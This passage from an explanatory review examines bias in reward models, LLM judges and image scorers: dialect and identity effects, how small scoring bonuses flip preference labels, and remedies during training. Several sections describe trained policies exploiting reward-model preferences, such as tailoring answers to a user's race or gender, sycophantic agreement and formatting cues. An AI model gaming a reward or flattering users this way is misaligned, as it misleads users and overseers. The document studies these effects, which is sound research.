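The second set doesn't show that reward models treat African American English fairly, either. The models scored these texts without a prompt, and a model that doesn't give dialect lower scores in a tweet might do so in a chatbot's answer. To find out, an auditor would need answers to real prompts, with each answer written in both dialects by speakers of African American English.

Mire and colleagues also varied the dialect of the prompt. Every reward model preferred an answer in mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American English. The effect sizes were 0.34 to 0.85 after a prompt in African American English and 0.39 to 0.96 after one in mainstream English, so the user's dialect made little difference. This comparison used the rule-based translations, so odd spelling could also explain part of the preference.

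### Newer evidence on dialect

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in mainstream English and African American English. Eight showed a significant difference between the dialects. Average scores were higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. All the effects were small, at no more than 0.25 standard deviations. Yang concludes that the reward models' dialect preferences are unstable.

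Yang changed the dialect of the problem and scored the same correct answer each time. This design can't establish that evaluators favour certain ways of writing. As with the prompts that mentioned a user's gender, the differences could come from the constant that training leaves undetermined for each prompt. Scoring both a correct and an incorrect answer under each version, then subtracting one score from the other, would have removed that constant.

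Another of Yang's results helps to interpret the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found. Nine small language models were about 3.1 percentage points less accurate on problems written in African American English than on problems in mainstream English. Random spelling errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't seem to explain the difficulty. GPT-5.5 also did worse on problems in African American English, so the gap persists in stronger models.

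*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) checked for translation errors in a different way. A language model translated 17,479 tweets from African American English into mainstream English and back again, and six open models labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral. The original and mainstream versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers kept only tweets whose back-translation had the same label as the original and sounded natural to native speakers, the range was still 13% to 48%. Translation errors therefore explain little of the difference. The same check would work for a judge's scores, although labelling sentiment isn't the same as judging quality.

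### Dialect, or just unfamiliar text?

Evaluators may prefer text that is predictable to them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) raises the possibility that judges' apparent preferences between languages come from a preference for low perplexity. The same could be true of dialects. In the study by Abdullah and Orji, the average perplexity was 243 for African American English and 71 for mainstream English. Standard Nigerian English had the lowest, at 46, and it also attracted fewer negative adjectives than mainstream English. This fits the explanation, but four varieties of English are too few to test it.

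Results from other languages fit less well with a simple preference for familiar text. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave evaluators the same content in different languages. LLM judges scored Hindi and Hebrew highest and placed Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom, with a gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Reward models gave English the lowest score. Language models usually see far more English than Hindi in training, so a preference for familiar text should have produced the opposite order.

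As with rare names, text in some dialects could score lower because it is less predictable, but the scores would still be lower. This explanation matters mainly for the remedy, because if it is right, a developer could look for a general correction for perplexity instead of treating each dialect separately.

In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models and a group of native speakers rated Japanese texts without knowing who had written them. Both rated non-native writing lower, most of all for fluency. The lower fluency ratings may be accurate, but the models also rated the writers as less competent and less warm, and awkward grammar is poor evidence of either trait.

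### A parallel from image scorers

Auditors of image scorers also have to work with imperfect edits. Developers use these scorers, which are reward models for pictures, to filter training data and improve the output of image generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared scores for sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Two scorers, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the accompanying text was negative.

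They also adjusted generated pictures to raise their scores. With either of these two scorers, more than 80% of the pictures that had shown a Black person appeared to show a White person afterwards. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched pictures weren't strict counterfactuals, since details such as earrings, facial hair or the background sometimes changed too.

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) made a much narrower change, lightening or darkening only the skin in a picture. On 54 computer-generated faces, a scorer called LAION-Aesthetics clearly favoured darker skin. On 210 real photographs, it favoured lighter skin, but the preference was less than a sixth as large. The scorer mostly gave edited photographs lower scores than the originals, whether the skin was lightened or darkened. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered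 the score by a similar amount, so the scorer was mainly reacting to the editing.

Xu argues that audits using only generated images can get both the direction and the size of a bias wrong. The evidence supports this for LAION-Aesthetics, but results for the other three scorers were mixed. For PickScore, for example, the effects shrank on real photographs without reversing. Xu attributes the difference to how the generator draws skin. That doesn't fully explain why the same edit had opposite effects, because the rest of each image stayed the same in both tests.

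The two audits don't contradict each other, because skin lightness is only one of the features that make a person look Black or White. Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

Xu's control would also be useful for text. Before attributing a difference in scores to dialect or jargon, an auditor could have a language model paraphrase the text without changing that feature. If the paraphrase changes the score as much as the feature does, the audit has mainly measured the effect of rewriting. Testing both human-written and machine-written base documents would show whether the result depends on their source.

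### When is style part of quality?

Even a rewrite that changes only the feature being tested wouldn't show whether an evaluator ought to ignore that feature. Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf but may spoil a letter of condolence. A technical term can be right for a doctor and useless to a patient. The same problem arose with résumés, where some gendered descriptions sounded like real qualifications.

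Bharadwaj and colleagues use human preferences as the standard. This works fairly well for vagueness, because the people who judged the answers were the kind of people the answers were for. It works badly for dialect, because an evaluator that agreed perfectly with biased raters would have the same bias. The native speakers in the Japanese study marked down non-native writing just as the models did, and Mire and colleagues note that people who don't speak African American English often perceive it as obscene or offensive.

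The right standard for dialect depends on whether the user or the chatbot is writing. A user who asks a maths question in African American English should get an equally good answer, so an evaluator should not favour a worse one because of the request's dialect. The right dialect for the answer is less clear. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that scores answers in mainstream English higher may therefore match what many of these users want from a chatbot, but it would go against the wishes of those who want answers in African American English.

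When the text is a person's own work, such as an essay or a job application, the purpose of the assessment should determine whether grammar counts. It has to count in a test of formal written English, but in a chemistry test it should count only if it makes the answer unclear. An auditor can change only the dialect of a chemistry answer and ask the judge to score correctness and language separately. A drop in the correctness score would be hard to defend, because the chemistry is the same.

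## Does bias in the evaluator reach the trained model, and can it be reduced?

A small bias in an evaluator can grow when a developer trains a model on the evaluator's scores. In an October 2026 experiment, training against a reward model made a language model more helpful but made it treat users of different races and genders less similarly. Four remedies reduced this effect, but none eliminated it. Researchers have tested most other remedies only on evaluators, without training a model on their scores.

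### How a small bonus flips labels

Suppose that a judge compares pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair names a famous hospital. The difference in quality between the two answers follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge adds 0.2 points to the answer that names the hospital, then picks the higher total. This changes the verdict only when the other answer is better by less than 0.2 points:

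share of labels flipped = Φ(0.2 / 2) − 0.5 = 0.040

About 4% of the labels are therefore wrong, and answers that name the hospital win 54% of the time instead of 50%. All the wrong labels come from near-ties. The share depends on how much the answers usually differ in quality:

| Standard deviation of the quality difference | Labels flipped by a bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% |
| 1 | 7.9% |
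| 2 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% |

A developer will get more wrong labels from comparing several answers by the same model, which are often about equally good, than from comparing good answers with bad ones.

If the judge instead chooses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, the bonus affects every pair but matters most for close ones. It raises the hospital answer's chance of winning from 50.0% to 55.0% when the answers are equally good, and from 98.2% to 98.5% when the hospital answer is already 4 points better. With a standard deviation of 2, the bonus changes about 3% of labels.

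For a real reward model, the share of labels flipped by bias may be even smaller. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave a bonus of about 0.09 to 0.15 points to answers written for the race or gender in the prompt. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, it scored the answer people preferred 4.36 points higher on average and agreed with people on 80% of pairs. If these score differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 5.1 points, and a bonus of 0.15 would flip only 0.8% of labels. An auditor who had only the labels would need about 30,000 pairs to detect this effect reliably.

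### Why training can exploit a weak preference

In the usual training objective, a number called β sets how strongly the training holds the policy close to the starting model. In the ideal result,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A cue that adds 0.2 points therefore multiplies the odds of its appearing by exp(0.2/β). If 10% of answers named the hospital before training, and naming it has nothing to do with quality, the result would be:

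| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers naming the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | Over 99.9% |

Better medical advice would also raise the score, but a policy can add a hospital's name much more easily. Real training stops well short of the ideal result, so the table shows which way training pushes the policy and is not a forecast.

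*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for answers that agree with the user. It concludes that optimisation can amplify this bias but can't create it, so the bias must come from the reward. Under weak optimisation, the effect depends on the average difference in reward between answers that agree and answers that don't, but under strong optimisation the few highest-scoring answers matter more and can reverse the direction of the effect. An audit that measures only an average gap could therefore predict the wrong outcome for a heavily trained policy.

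Experiments on style support the idea that an evaluator's bias can reach the trained model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biased examples containing a particular format significantly changed a reward model's preferences, even when they made up less than 1% of its training data. Common training methods then easily exploited those preferences. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), sample answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3, both released in 2024, became longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks after the models were trained on an ordinary reward model's labels. Intervening inside the reward model while it scored answers largely prevented these changes. Neither study tested identity cues.

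### What training did to matched users

Demir and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with race and gender. They first tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned people. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on only the matched prompts where they thought race or gender should make no difference. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GRPO favoured those that the Skywork reward model scored above average.

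The scores rose, including on new prompts that didn't mention people. But group differences grew as well:

- On 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups widened.
- On questions where the right answer is to treat two groups equally, accuracy fell below that of every model trained with a remedy.
- In open-ended answers, ratings fell for all four things measured: equal substance, equal assumptions about ability, equal tone and the absence of unrequested comments about identity.

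The change in the reward model's scores fits this pattern. For prompts that named one group, the researchers compared answers written for that group with answers written for the other group, after swapping the words for race or gender to match the prompt. Before training, both sets of answers scored about the same. After training, the answers written for the group in the prompt scored higher. The policy had learned to tailor its answers in ways the reward model favoured.

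The BBQ questions about stereotypes missed the problem. The trained model looked less biased on them than the starting model did.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can increase differences between groups, but weaker evidence about how much of the increase comes from the reward model's bias. Demir and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with a reward that ignored identity. They also measured the yes-or-no gap in log odds, so training that only doubled the model's confidence in every decision would double the gap. Every prompt in these runs stated someone's race or gender, which is rare in ordinary use and may have taught the model to talk about race and gender.

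Three AI judges rated the open-ended answers. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only modest (weighted kappa 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise, but not any bias the judges share. Each judge also saw only one answer from a pair and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other user.

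### Four remedies during training

Demir and colleagues compared four changes to the training:

| Method | What it does | Typical remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Makes the next-word probabilities similar under both prompts | Short phrases about identity, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages an answer's score under both prompts, swapping words for race or gender | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comments about identity |
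| Reward Expectation Matching | Makes the average scores of the two groups' answers similar | Identity or diversity themes for one group, and differences in substance |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Does the same, but compares both sets of answers under the same prompt | Mostly unrequested comments or disclaimers |

Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. In one example, the model described a male change management executive's role in general business terms but made gender inclusion central to a female executive's role.

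Averaging the scores has a different weakness because it does not penalise a gap between them. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Demir and colleagues suspect that comments about identity score well under both prompts, which would explain why the policy wrote so many.

Reward Expectation Matching penalises a gap between scores from different prompts, but reward training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which may account for part of that gap. The transformed version cancels the constant by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. For the female user's prompt, it takes the answers written for the male user, changes words such as "he" to "she", and compares their scores with those of the answers written for the female user.

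The transformed version got the best ratings for open-ended answers, and all the methods got similar scores on new prompts. But no method brought the model back to the equal treatment it started with. Under Reward Expectation Matching, for example, the gap in yes-or-no decisions ended far above its starting level.

Demir and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of prompts, including some where identity should change the answer. They applied either Reward Symmetrization or the transformed method only to the prompts where identity shouldn't change the answer. The open-ended answers improved, but the gap in yes-or-no decisions ended up as large as with ordinary training. The transformed method also did worse than ordinary training on multiple-choice questions that called for different treatment.

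All four methods used the same Black/White and female/male contrasts for training and testing, and the main results for yes-or-no decisions use explicit descriptions. The results don't show whether the remedies would work for names, dialects or other groups.

### Remedies that leave the evaluator unchanged

The simplest remedy is to remove the name, because a name that isn't in the judge's input can't directly affect its judgment. Tests of this remedy need to check whether the removal is complete and whether it discards anything relevant. In the résumé studies, a classifier could often recover an applicant's gender after researchers had deleted the direct references to it. Removing the user's sex from a question about cancer screening would also be wrong, because it matters to the answer.

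*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) has a useful design for testing whether bias has been removed. It tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on 65 decision scenarios, each with one version that omitted race and gender and eight that stated both. Comparing the answers with and without this information shows whether stating an identity raises or lowers the answer, which a comparison between two groups can't show.

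Asking a judge to be fair is easy, but it failed in some of the hiring audits described earlier. More elaborate prompts may help for other reasons. *Judging the Judges* (2026) lists several strategies that need only one call, such as a five-part scoring guide or step-by-step reasoning, and others that need two or three, such as a majority vote of three calls to the same model.

Voting makes a judge more consistent, which reduces random errors but can strengthen a bias. Suppose a judge favours the answer naming the hospital in 54% of near-ties, and its three verdicts are independent. The majority will favour that answer in 3 × 0.54² − 2 × 0.54³, or 56%, of cases.

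Averaging over swapped versions avoids this. If a judge scores an answer once with Emily's name and once with Lakisha's, averaging the two scores gives both versions the same final score. This doubles the number of calls and works only for cues that can be swapped cleanly. When the name isn't needed, removing it would have the same effect with fewer calls. Reward Symmetrization showed that equal scores for matched answers don't stop a policy from learning to produce other content about identity that scores well.

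### Adding cues to the training data

Kumar and colleagues tried to make their reward models ignore prefixes such as "I am a woman." They made three extra copies of each training record. In each copy, they put randomly chosen prefixes on the two answers and kept the original preference label. The prefixes then no longer predicted which answer people preferred, so training was less likely to teach the models to use them.

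The test used reward models built on Llama 2 7B, from 2023. The prefixes changed accuracy much less than before, and accuracy without prefixes barely fell. The main drawback was the need for additional training data. However, the models now clearly preferred answers with no prefix, so mentioning identity still affected how they scored an answer.

Unlike most studies of this kind, this one also tested cues not used in training. Training with race prefixes reduced the effect of gender prefixes, and vice versa, though less than training with the matching prefixes did. This is encouraging, but all the prefixes have the same form, "I am" followed by a group, so the result doesn't show that the models would ignore a name in the middle of an answer. The researchers also didn't train a policy.

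### Fairness constraints

Choi and colleagues changed the objective of reward training instead of its data. Their method adds a penalty when the reward model's agreement with human preferences differs between groups, and keeps raising the penalty while the difference exceeds a chosen limit. The method needs demographic information about the training records, and its guarantee weakens when the smallest group has few records.

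The study trained three small models from 2024 on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records people's backgrounds, and tested them on BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer. With a constraint requiring equal average agreement across groups, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2 2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3 Mini, and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Accuracy on these questions changed by less than one point for Gemma and Qwen, and rose by four points for Phi.

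The test questions differed from the training data, which makes this test more independent than most. But the comparison was with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraint.

Choi and colleagues also present a theorem that a fairer reward leads to a policy at least as fair, within a small margin. That doesn't guarantee equal treatment of matched users. A reward model could favour detailed answers for men and simple ones for women, yet agree with people equally often for both groups. Even the constraint they call counterfactual fairness compares group averages within categories such as age, without swapping a person's identity. Their experiments used the reward model to choose between fixed options or to pick the best of ten answers, so they didn't test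 whether fairness persists after reinforcement learning.

### Teaching evaluators to resist cues

Zhou and colleagues trained evaluators on wrong answers that carried misleading cues. GPT-4o wrote plausible but faulty answers with a feature such as a confident tone or an invented reference, and the evaluator learned to choose the better answer. They tested this on small models from 2024:

| Evaluator | Training | Correct choices that a cue made wrong | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues |
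|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Without the new examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | With the new examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | With the new examples | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
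| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | With the new examples | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Training on the new examples made the evaluators much harder to mislead, but their accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test of judging, was about 3 to 4 points lower than that of the same kind of evaluator trained without them. Results on other general tests were mixed.

The last two columns suggest overcorrection. An evaluator that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate with and without them. These evaluators were more accurate when the cues were present, probably because they had learned that a cue usually marks the worse answer. The tests used the same types of cue as the training, and the style tests also put the cue in the worse answer. A similar problem arose when researchers retrained reward models to resist jargon and lists.

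For race and gender, this approach could increase bias. The training examples put the identity cue in a wrong answer, while the test puts a sentence such as "I am black" in the better one. An evaluator that had learned to penalize such sentences would do worse on those test pairs. Those pairs make up only 14% of the judges' test and 21% of the reward models', so the overall results could improve even if racial bias grew. The results after training combine all types of cue, so they don't show whether this happened.

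### Calibrating a judge to human preferences

A developer can also correct a judge's verdicts without retraining it. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that compares the judge's confidence with how often people preferred each answer. If the judge is 80% confident in a group of comparisons where people agree with it only 65% of the time, the method lowers its confidence there. The method can find such groups from numerical representations of the answers, so the developer doesn't have to specify what the comparisons in a group have in common.

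The main experiment used Muse-Glimmer-30B, a 2026 model, as the judge and five datasets of human preferences for the tests. The median error fell by 64% for groups defined by answer order, 60% for those defined by length and 46% for those defined by the model family that wrote the answers. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. The method needs only one call per comparison, but it needs many human labels. The remaining error for answer order was 2.8% on the largest dataset, which had 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709.

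This measure of bias differs from the one in a correspondence audit. A judge that averages its verdicts over both orders can't systematically favour the first answer, but it may still have an error on this measure because it is generally overconfident. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better calibration rather than less sensitivity to the cue.

The tests didn't include names, race or gender. For those cues, as for dialect, the human raters may be biased, and calibration could then introduce their bias into a judge that had previously ignored the name.
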